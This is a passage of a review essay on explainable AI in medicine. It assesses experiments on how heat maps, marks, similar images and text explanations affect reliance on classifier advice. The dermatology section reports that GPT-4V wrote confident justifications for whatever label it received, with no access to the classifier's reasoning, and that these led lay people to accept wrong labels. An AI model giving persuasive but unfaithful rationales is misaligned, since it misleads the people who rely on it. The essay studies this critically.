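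Some of the differences may be due to chance. The same person would not give identical estimates if she repeated a stage, and the researchers did not do a second run without explanations to measure this variation. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, and are not trained to judge gestational age by eye. Several found the comparisons confusing, for instance because the highlighted areas seemed unrelated to the image they were assessing.

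Expertise in the task may matter more than general experience. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports an experiment with 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists. It found a benefit only for the internal and emergency physicians, who were not experts in reading X-rays. The radiologists were already right in most cases, so they had little room to improve. The experiment may also have missed a small benefit for radiologists, because the analysis covered only six patients and the researchers recruited fewer than the 128 people they wanted in each group.

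The least experienced radiologists in Pesapane's experiment also benefited most from heat maps. Their rate of following wrong advice fell from 41.7 per cent without the maps to 20.0 per cent with them. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 30.0 per cent to about 17 per cent of altered cases. Each group had only two members, so one unusual radiologist could have produced the pattern.

### Comparison conditions and repeated readings

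Experiments with weak comparisons tend to make explanations look better than they are. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images, always first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they needed about a quarter less time. But they would probably have been faster on a second reading anyway, and might have noticed things they had missed. To separate the effect of the maps from that of a second reading, some of the radiologists needed to start with the maps or reread the images without them.

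The order of the conditions was also fixed in the experiments with neurosurgeons, mammograms and fetal scans. In the neurosurgeons' case, this strengthens the evidence that the heat maps helped little, because they added less than one percentage point even with the advantage of coming last. Kayser and colleagues avoided the problem by varying the order and never showing a participant the same image twice. Gaube and colleagues also varied the order.

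The experiments also include more wrong advice than clinicians would meet in ordinary work, because researchers would otherwise need far more cases to measure how clinicians respond to errors. Pesapane's team acknowledges that a 30 per cent error rate is far above what a deployed system would produce, and half of their mammograms showed cancer. Clinicians may stay alert when they meet an error every few cases, but stop checking when errors are rare. The experiments can show whether an explanation changes the response to an error, but not how often clinicians will follow wrong advice in ordinary work.

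### Marks that show where a lesion is

Some of the disagreement comes from using the word "explanation" for two different things. A Grad-CAM map is meant to show which parts of the image influenced the classifier. A mark around a bleed is a claim that the patient has a bleed there. Commercial products often provide such marks. Novak (2026) describes qER, a tool for head CT scans that lists the abnormalities it has detected and highlights their locations on the images.

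A radiologist can check such a mark by looking at the marked spot. If she sees a bleed she had overlooked, the mark has helped her, whether or not it reflects how the software chose its label. This may be why Gaube and colleagues found that annotations helped most with bleeds that were hard to see. It is less clear how a mark helps when the software has missed a bleed, since it then has nothing to mark. Correct marks don't always help either. Kayser and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing the location of suspected nodules on chest X-rays did not improve performance.

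An accurate mark may even come from a different part of the program than the label. Suppose one part labels a head scan "bleed" because of text the scanner prints on its images, while another part has learned from doctors' outlines to draw boxes around bleeds. If the scan does contain a bleed, the box helps the radiologist make the right diagnosis, but an auditor who relied on the box would miss that the label was based on the printed text.

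## Experiments with doctors and the public judging skin images

Someone who uses a phone app to label a photo of a mole usually cannot check the label, whereas a radiologist can check a box drawn around a bleed. No doctor has to review the app's label before the user acts on it. The preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments comparing how 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians responded to the same kinds of explanation. Ghassemi, who had earlier argued for validation instead of explanations, is a coauthor.

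The lay participants first read a short guide to recognising melanoma, then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers drew the photographs from a pool of 82, divided evenly between melanomas and harmless moles and between light and dark skin. The classifier labelled 10 of each participant's 12 photographs correctly, which is close to its real accuracy.

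The physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions that doctors tend to diagnose less well on dark skin. On average, each physician received 9.5 right labels and 2.5 wrong ones.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats. One showed only the label and the classifier's confidence score. Each of the others added either a Grad-CAM map, three similar images with the same label, or a text explanation. Participants also differed in when they saw the AI's output. Some judged each photograph first and could then revise their answer, while others saw the output from the start.

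### Right and wrong advice to lay people

Lay people judged 69.7 per cent of the photographs correctly unaided, and 75.8 per cent after seeing the AI's output. The change depended on whether the AI's label was right and on what was shown with it. The first two columns below give the change in percentage points. The last column combines them, weighted for 10 right labels out of 12, and is within about 0.1 points of the overall gains that Xu and colleagues report.

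| Shown to lay people | Label right | Label wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 |
| With a Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

For example, the net change for the bare label is (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6)/12, or 4.7 points. Text had the best average but also did the most harm when the label was wrong. Heat maps made little difference in either direction.

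In every format, wrong labels lowered people's accuracy more than right labels raised it. People were right about 70 per cent of the time on their own, so they had more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct. The larger drop therefore does not mean that they followed wrong labels more readily.

Let $p$ be the share of labels that are right. If the effects in the table stayed constant, text would give a higher average accuracy than the bare label whenever

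$$13.4p-21.1(1-p) > 8.6p-14.6(1-p)$$

This holds when $p$ is above about 58 per cent. At that point, both formats would leave people about 1.3 points less accurate than deciding alone. Text starts to improve on deciding alone at about 61 per cent, and the bare label at about 63 per cent. On these figures, text would have the better average for any classifier accurate enough to be worth using.

The effects would probably change with the error rate, since people may check less when errors are rare. The estimates are also imprecise. Compared with the bare label, text widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong labels by a statistically significant 11.3 points (p = 0.032). The extra benefit from right labels, the extra harm from wrong ones and the difference in overall gain were each not significant.

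### Who bears the errors

Suppose lay people judge 1,200 moles, and the classifier labels 1,000 correctly and 200 incorrectly. Adding a text explanation to the label would lead to 48 more right decisions among the 1,000 and 13 more wrong decisions among the 200. A company that reports average accuracy would show a net gain of 35 right decisions. The 13 people left worse off would all have moles that the classifier mislabeled, and the explanation would have made them less likely to notice the error.

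This trade makes text the worse choice if each added error does more than about 3.7 times (48/13) as much harm as each added right decision prevents. That could easily be true if the errors are missed melanomas and the right decisions mostly spare people an unnecessary visit to the doctor. Across all four formats, the AI's output raised lay people's accuracy by 11.1 points for harmless moles and by only 0.5 points for melanomas, which was not significant. The average gain therefore came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. Xu and colleagues do not give this breakdown for the extra errors with text, so those errors may have been missed melanomas, false alarms or both.

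Some groups may also receive more wrong labels than others. Xu and colleagues trained their classifier to perform similarly on light and dark skin, and its accuracy differed by 2.1 points between the two, compared with 9.1 points under ordinary training. A persuasive explanation for a classifier trained the ordinary way would lead more people with dark skin to accept wrong labels, because they would receive more of them.

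Lay people's accuracy was 3.3 points higher for light skin before they saw the AI's output and 1.7 points higher afterwards, but the change in the gap was not significant. Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which a classifier that was right only 47 per cent of the time widened the gap in physicians' accuracy.

The experiment simplifies the decision that app users face, because naming a skin condition is only part of deciding whether to see a doctor. Lutton (2026) describes a randomised experiment in *JAMA Dermatology* in which people identified skin conditions from photographs. They were right in 22.8 per cent of cases with an AI tool and 7.9 per cent without it, but the tool did not improve their understanding of what to do next.

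### Why the text persuaded people

The text explanations could have been faithful only by coincidence. The classifier chose the label, and the researchers then sent the photograph and the label to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4, with an instruction to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier chose the label. It wrote a justification for whatever label it received, as did the text generator in Kayser and colleagues' X-ray experiment.

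According to Xu and colleagues, the justifications rarely mentioned signs that were absent from the picture, but often cited criteria that were only partly met or hard to see. In one case, the classifier labelled an unusual but benign mole "melanoma", and the justification was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, and a lay person can see it in the photograph but is less likely to know that benign moles can be asymmetrical too.

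Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the label was right but the explanation had a low rating, text raised lay people's accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps did and about 9 points more than similar images did. When the explanation had a high rating, text had no such advantage. Lay people apparently followed text that experts considered poor.

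When the label was wrong, highly rated text explanations lowered accuracy by 12 points more than highly rated heat maps did. Wrong labels with text also weakened the link between participants' confidence and their accuracy, so their doubts became a less useful warning of mistakes.

Some of this may be due to the wording. The instruction told GPT-4V to be brief and list only criteria it was certain of, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge may have produced a confident tone. They collected the data in 2024, and a current model instructed to mention evidence against the label might have a different effect.

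### Physicians given the same formats

The physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5 per cent of cases without AI, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1 per cent. They had only a photograph, with no patient history or examination. The AI's output improved both figures substantially. The gains in percentage points were:

| Shown to physicians | First diagnosis right | One of three diagnoses right |
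|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| With a Grad-CAM map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| With similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| With a text explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Two summaries of these results claim more than the figures support. The preprint's abstract describes physicians as "benefiting irrespective of AI accuracy", but when the label was wrong, their accuracy changed by between 0 and 2.1 points, and none of the changes was significant. They were not measurably harmed, but they did not benefit either. MIT's account, Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, emphasises that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That was true for the first diagnosis, but heat maps were best when any of the three diagnoses counted. Text came last on both measures, though its 8.1-point disadvantage for the first diagnosis was not significant.

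Text had one advantage for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with text than without AI. The correlation was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI, a significant difference. A better match could help a physician decide when to refer a patient to a dermatologist.

Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians' expertise protects them from wrong advice, but the physicians' low starting accuracy makes this hard to establish. A wrong label can lower accuracy only if it leads someone to give up a right answer. If physicians were as accurate on the photographs with wrong labels as on the others, each had on average only 0.3 right answers to lose (2.5 × 0.115), compared with about 1.4 for a lay participant (2 × 0.697). A physician who switched from her own wrong diagnosis to the classifier's wrong one would have followed bad advice with no change in her accuracy.

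The researchers also tested 320 medical students to compare people with different training on the same task. They called participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, and 7.3 percentage points higher among people with less knowledge of skin disease. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department at Columbia, DBMI, presents the comparison with students as evidence that resilience grows with clinical experience.

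But this definition also counts people who never followed the AI. A physician who ignored it and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would have about a three in four chance of misjudging every wrongly labelled photograph. If she got any of the other photographs right, she would count as deferential. Less knowledgeable participants are more likely to misjudge all the wrongly labelled photographs, so part of the difference between students and physicians may reflect skill rather than deference.

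The same problem also affects the study's conclusion that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Before seeing the AI's output, deferential lay people were right 65.8 per cent of the time, and the others 72.5 per cent. But if two people ignored the AI, and one was right 60 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, the first would have a 16 per cent chance of misjudging both photographs with wrong labels, and the second a 4 per cent chance. Less accurate participants would therefore look more deferential even if everyone ignored the AI.

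### Seeing the AI's answer first

Participants who saw the AI's output from the start later reconsidered each answer with the output hidden, so everyone made two decisions per photograph. By the second decision, those who saw the output first and those who saw it later had received the same information. Their accuracy then differed by only 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 points among physicians, and neither difference was significant.

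The order seemed to matter more for deference. When the AI's output came first, the share of deferential participants was on average 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people. The largest increase among physicians was 19.0 points, for those who saw text. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, none of these increases was significant, and the 19-point increase shrank to 12. Xu and colleagues call the results "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but the results do not show that this safeguard works. They are a reason to test it, which other researchers have done.

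### Dermatologists who kept their own view

Specialists who examine moles every day start with more correct answers than Xu and colleagues' physicians did, so wrong advice from an AI could change more correct answers to incorrect ones. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years of experience, to classify 24 photographs as benign or malignant. The dermatologists rated each photograph on a scale from 0 to 100, saw a simulated AI's rating without any explanation, and could then revise their own. They knew the AI was about 80 per cent accurate. It was wrong on five of the 24 photographs.

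The advice raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point. Most dermatologists simply kept their first answer:

| First answer and advice | Cases | Changed to match the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer wrong, advice right | 1,384 | 139 (10.0%) |
| Answer right, advice wrong | 569 | 82 (14.4%) |

The dermatologists missed 90 per cent of the chances to correct a mistake. They were also slightly more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, so their caution did not protect them especially well. Right advice raised accuracy by 3 points and wrong advice lowered it by 7. Advice improved accuracy overall only because it was right much more often than it was wrong.

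The scoring may explain part of the difference between 10.0 and 14.4 per cent. Küper and colleagues counted marks near the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" after wrong advice therefore went from right to wrong, while one who made the same move after right advice was still scored as wrong. Dermatologists relied slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice when reliance was measured by how far they moved their marks towards the advice.

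Dermatologists who trusted the system more were more likely to correct their mistakes, but also more likely to abandon right answers. More experienced dermatologists trusted it less and did both less often. An explanation that was merely persuasive would probably also make both more likely. Küper and colleagues nevertheless suggest that explanations might help experienced doctors see when the AI's advice deserves attention.

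### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues tested explanations designed for specialists. Like Ghassemi and colleagues, they object to ordinary heat maps because the doctor has to guess why a region matters, so they trained their classifier on explanations that dermatologists had written and marked on images. The classifier names the characteristics that support its diagnosis and shows where they are.

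The study involved 116 clinicians, according to the later *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. They were significantly more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave explanations than when it gave only a diagnosis. According to Küper and colleagues' summary of the results, AI advice made the clinicians more accurate than they were alone, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further.

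A later experiment by the same group did find that explanations improved accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 magnified images while an eye tracker or webcam recorded where they looked. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles identified correctly, was 79.9 per cent with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations as well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.013) and amounts to roughly half an image in 16.

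The dermatologists saw explanations only for images they had already diagnosed, so some of the gain may come from having a second look, as in the X-ray and mammogram experiments with a fixed order. The average gain also combines very different results: 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, 22 did equally well and 20 did worse.

Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system's diagnosis and when a lesion was complex. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as greater mental effort, so disagreement seems to have made the dermatologists look harder. A dermatologist who makes the same mistake as the classifier has no disagreement to prompt a closer look, and an explanation that names familiar characteristics may make her more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

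## Experiments on ways to reduce over-reliance

When a dermatologist makes the same mistake as the classifier, an explanation often fails to prompt her to look again. Researchers have proposed two reasons for this, which suggest different remedies. They have tested most of these remedies on lay people, often with tasks that have little to do with medical images.

### Two accounts of why explanations fail

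One account, described in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), is that people rarely study individual explanations. They take the fact that an AI explains itself as a sign of competence and trust it more in general. The paper cites *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which tested an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. Similarly, in an experiment by Yi and colleagues with 220 physicians, physicians tended to trust the AI more quickly when it highlighted part of the X-ray, regardless of its accuracy, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*.

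Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) give the other account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Checking an explanation often takes about as much work as doing the task, so many people accept the answer unchecked.

A simplified calculation illustrates this. Suppose the AI is right with probability $p$, a right answer is worth $b$, and checking costs effort $c$ but always reveals the right answer. Checking is then worthwhile if

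$$(1-p)\,b>c$$

If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking each answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, checking is worth only 1 cent. People would therefore check less as classifiers improve, unless checking becomes easier or mistakes become more serious.

The two accounts make different predictions about explanations that are hard to read. If people treat explanations as a sign of competence, a hard-to-read explanation should still make them accept more wrong answers. If people over-rely on the AI because checking takes effort, such an explanation should have little effect, while one that is quick to check should reduce over-reliance, especially on hard tasks. Both accounts may be partly right. Buçinca and colleagues themselves suggest that people fall back on a general impression of the AI because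 studying every explanation is hard work.

### Making an explanation easier to check than the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effort account in five experiments with 731 lay people, who solved mazes instead of judging photographs. A simulated AI chose one of four exits, was right 80 per cent of the time, and highlighted a path to its chosen exit as an explanation. When the exit was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

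The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 by 50 cells, but made no clear difference in small and medium-sized ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to check, and people given them accepted wrong exits about as often as people given no explanation. In a separate experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The strongest result came from a small exploratory test in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

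The written directions did not make people trust the AI more, which is evidence against the competence account. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately avoided anything known to affect trust, such as describing the AI in human terms or stating its accuracy. This may also have weakened any impression of competence an explanation would otherwise create.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to image classifiers. People can check a maze solution by seeing that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but they cannot confirm pneumonia from a heat map over a lung. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that highlighted image patches give incomplete information about a model and that their theory still needs testing in that setting. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify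 the answer, and that for most tasks no kind of explanation makes verification easy.

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tried to make a classifier's diagnosis easier to verify. Next to the patient's chest X-ray, their software displayed four X-rays that other physicians had recognised as showing the same diagnosis. The 69 participants, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays, and the classifier was right about two thirds of them. The physicians' average accuracy was:

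| Shown with the X-ray | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

The examples helped slightly more than the other two kinds of advice when the classifier was right, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm a difference. No format helped when the classifier was wrong. Solomon and colleagues infer that the physicians then fell back on their own expertise. The figures cannot establish this, because physicians without AI were right about only 24 per cent of these X-rays, which left few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Xu and colleagues' experiment with primary care physicians has the same limitation.

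### Deciding first, or waiting for advice

Designers can change when people see an explanation rather than the explanation itself. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 lay people and photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI suggested a swap, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and estimated how each replacement would change the meal. The AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals because it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so a careful reader could notice that the ingredient was missing from the list.

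Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs "cognitive forcing functions", because they are meant to make people think before they accept an answer. The results for choosing the ingredient to remove were:

| | AI wrong: followed the AI | AI wrong: chose correctly | All meals: chose correctly |
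|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Decide first, wait or click | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people who received wrong advice still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Over-reliance on the complete decision, which included the replacement, fell from 30 to 26 per cent, but this drop was not significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a simple delay.

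In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but average ratings of trust and preference did not differ significantly. The paper's statement that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most is therefore stronger than its data support. Participants who trusted or liked the system more did tend to perform worse when it was wrong. Among those who said they enjoy demanding thinking, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 77 to 57 per cent, but these participants also trusted and liked the designs less. Among the others, the drop from 50 to 37 per cent was not significant. If a hospital introduced such a design, the people who benefited most might therefore also resist it most.

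*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested having professionals make their own decisions before seeing the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays of 40 dogs. For each of 33 possible findings, such as an abnormality in the chest, the AI gave a confidence score and flagged the finding if the score was high enough. It gave no explanations. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own findings.

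Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 71 per cent of the flagged findings, compared with 65 per cent for those who decided before seeing it. For the findings on which experts usually agree, deciding first raised accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 96 to 94 per cent when the AI was right. With so few radiologists, these differences are uncertain. The overall accuracy of 91 and 90 per cent is a poor measure of performance, because only 7 per cent of the possible findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93 per cent.

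Once the radiologists had committed to an answer, they changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements, although their first answer had disagreed with the AI far more often. *Calibrating Reliance* attributes clinicians' neglect of good advice to "self-anchoring bias", a tendency to stick to one's first judgement. The radiologists who decided first found the AI useful for 17 per cent of the images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group, though this difference was not significant. Deciding first did not measurably lengthen their work, but they rated the AI significantly lower for speeding it up.

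Other experiments with clinicians give little reason to expect a large benefit from only having them decide before they see the advice. In Xu and colleagues' skin-image experiment, the order had no significant effect on deference after adjustment. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, wrong advice without a heat map misled radiologists about as often whether they decided first or saw the advice from the start.

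### The cost of rejecting more right advice

A design that makes people more sceptical can also make them reject right advice. The meal experiment gives a rough idea of the cost. Since the AI was right for three quarters of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy with right advice fell from about 72 per cent when people saw the explanation at once to about 67 per cent with the forcing designs. Accuracy with wrong advice rose from 8 to 27 per cent. If these effects stayed the same for an AI that is right with probability $p$, the forcing designs would improve average accuracy only if

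$$19(1-p)>5p$$

This holds when $p$ is below about 79 per cent. The threshold is approximate because the published averages are rounded, and the effects would probably change with the AI's accuracy. Still, the calculation suggests that a forcing design could lower average accuracy if the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time. A hospital might accept that loss if the design prevents missed cancers and adds false alarms, but it would need to know how many of each to expect.

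Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting right advice on head scans did more harm than following wrong advice, which is a further reason for caution. Researchers who report only a fall in over-reliance leave out whether people also rejected more right advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which 240 people assessed car listings with an AI's help, covers both by counting how often people follow and override the AI separately for right and wrong advice.

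### Warning people about errors

A warning adds less work than a forced delay. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings on 175 university students, who diagnosed a fictitious disease from simulated images of tissue samples by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI gave a label without an explanation. It was wrong for 10 of the 60 images, all with 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light cells.

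One group of students read beforehand that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 per cent were correct, and a third received no figure. On the images where the AI was wrong, their error rates were 13, 20 and 29 per cent respectively. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group with no figure, and it appeared in the second half of the assisted task. Students without a figure followed the AI's mistakes more over time, while those who had read "20% wrong" remained cautious. The two wordings did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

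The students without a figure also gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate afterwards, 22 per cent when the true rate was 17 per cent. They had evidently noticed that it made mistakes, but knowing how often it was wrong did not tell them which answers to doubt, and they still followed many of its wrong answers.

The warning did no measurable harm on images where the AI was right. This is encouraging, but the students could classify nearly all of those images correctly by themselves, so they lost little if they distrusted the AI. A doctor looking for a faint bleed depends more on correct advice, and a warning might make her reject it.

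In a second experiment, a general message about possible errors and biases also made students less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. In a third, a warning gave some protection, but participants with AI still made more errors than those without it.

### Showing how the AI did on similar cases

A more specific warning would tell users when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 lay people, who used tables of personal details rather than images to predict whether the person described earned more than $80,000. The AI was right in 32 of 40 cases, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct.

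To estimate where the AI was likely to fail, the researchers trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases with a series of simple questions, to predict the AI's mistakes. Each end point of the tree contains a group of similar people. The software showed participants what share of that group the AI had classified correctly. Average scores in the five conditions were:

| Shown to participants | Correct decisions |
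|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not help participants choose when to follow the AI. Compared with showing the prediction alone, it raised the odds of following the AI by about a third for both right and wrong predictions, although only the increase for right ones was significant.

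Confidence scores and similar-case figures helped because they varied from case to case, but people also followed them when they were misleading. Behzad and colleagues chose the eight wrong predictions so that the figures were below 80 per cent for four and above 80 per cent for the other four. Compared with participants who saw the prediction alone, those who also saw the figures rejected more wrong predictions when the figures were low and accepted more when they were high.

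In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) base recommendations for physicians on the 272-participant study and describe the similar-case figure as especially valuable "when the AI was wrong but confident". The 2025 results do not support that description. In those cases, people who saw the similar-case figure followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction. They followed it slightly less often than people who saw its confidence, but the difference was not significant.

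An image classifier's maker could offer a similar figure, such as the classifier's accuracy on earlier X-rays from the same type of machine. This would help a doctor if the classifier often failed on portable X-rays and the software grouped them together. The figure could still mislead her if the classifier relied on a shortcut such as a hospital's marker. The classifier may have been very accurate on earlier X-rays with that marker, and the figure would then encourage her to trust it on the next X-ray that has the marker but shows healthy lungs.

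## Surveys, interviews and records from systems in use

Participants in these experiments know that no patient depends on their answers. Surveys and interviews reach people who work with AI or may soon do so, and records from hospitals and schools show what happened when people relied on a system. Few of these sources separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the system that produced it.

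### What makes clinicians say they trust AI

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 scenarios involving clinical AI. The scenarios combined eight features in different ways, so a statistical model could estimate how much each one affected the ratings. Three features concerned outcomes: the system's accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the prognosis. Five concerned how the system worked and fitted into the clinic: explainability, a familiar interface, agreement among the team, supervision and personalisation.

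Explainability affected trust about six times as much as stated accuracy did (estimated effects of 0.63 and 0.10). Its effect was smaller than that of a familiar interface (0.71) and about the same as that of agreement among colleagues (0.64). The five features that did not concern outcomes accounted for 80.3 per cent of the total effect. Per feature, they had about 2.4 times the effect of the three outcome features.

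How explainability compares with accuracy depends on which versions of each feature participants saw. Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent would probably change ratings less than raising it from 60 to 95 per cent. Each participant also rated only 16 combinations of features, and there would be 256 even if each of the eight features had just two versions. This design is better at estimating the average effect of explainability than at showing whether explainability raises trust just as much when the system is inaccurate, which is the dangerous case.

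The study also asked people to rate scenarios, which doesn't show how they would behave. Participants never had to accept or reject a label, and because the systems were imaginary, their explanations could not turn out to be misleading. A doctor who rates an explainable system highly may still overrule it at work.

Clinicians give a different answer when researchers ask them directly what matters. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, collected questionnaires from 41 health professionals and interviewed six. They ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as reasons to trust a system, though the participants consistently asked for explanations. The two results may both be right, because people can sincerely believe that validation should come first and still give higher ratings to a system that comes with explanations. The samples and questions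 differ too much to test this.

In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 participants each judged one of three scenarios. One system received a lower explainability rating than the other two (3.92, against 4.47 and 4.54), but its trustworthiness rating was not significantly lower. With so few people, the study could detect only fairly large differences.

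Patients may have other priorities. Researchers asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI system had diagnosed their rash, and to choose between two versions of the visit. According to NEJM Clinician, the versions differed in the clinician's presence, the AI's performance, its approval by respected organisations and its training data. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that the system's accuracy outweighed every other attribute, and that a clinician's presence made people 18.4 per cent more likely to choose a visit. Explanations were not among the attributes, so the survey cannot compare them with accuracy and does not contradict the Spanish result.

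### What the studies of trust measured

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, searched for studies that had measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Ten of 778 articles qualified. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two, depending on how clear and coherent the explanations were. A later review of medical imaging by Ud Din and colleagues found that trust increased in most studies.

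Seven of the ten studies involved images, and four of those seven reported more trust. This evidence is thin. One image study had two physicians and another had ten. In the largest, which had 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. Both measures are opinions, however, and a physician who likes AI may answer both questions favourably. In a survey of pathologists, about 70 per cent agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10 per cent disagreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

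The most useful observations come from a team that studied prescribing in cancer care, using tabular data rather than images. In interviews with 16 physicians and pharmacists, some said they skipped explanations that seemed redundant or took too long. Others misunderstood the explanations or looked only for confirmation of what they already thought. In a later study with 41 practitioners, explanations made people more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones, a problem that a survey measuring only trust would have missed.

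### What users of a bird app wanted

Merlin, a phone app with over a million downloads, identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 of its users for an hour each. They chose users ranging from beginning birders to ornithologists, and from people who knew nothing about AI to people who worked with it every day. Two did not know that the app used AI.

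Participants with a background in AI or a strong interest in birds wanted to know more about the system, but all 20 participants wanted information that would help them get better results. They planned to use explanations to decide when to trust an answer, learn to identify birds themselves, take photographs the app could handle more easily, and send useful feedback to the developers. Only the first use concerns reliance. An explanation could teach a beginner to recognise a wing bar even if the classifier had used something else, so users may like a tool for reasons unrelated to its faithfulness.

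Participants preferred explanations that named or showed parts of the bird, because these resembled the way people explain an identification. However, Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models, so they created mock-up explanations themselves. Participants therefore judged how useful and natural the formats looked, and the study could not test whether the explanations were faithful to the models.

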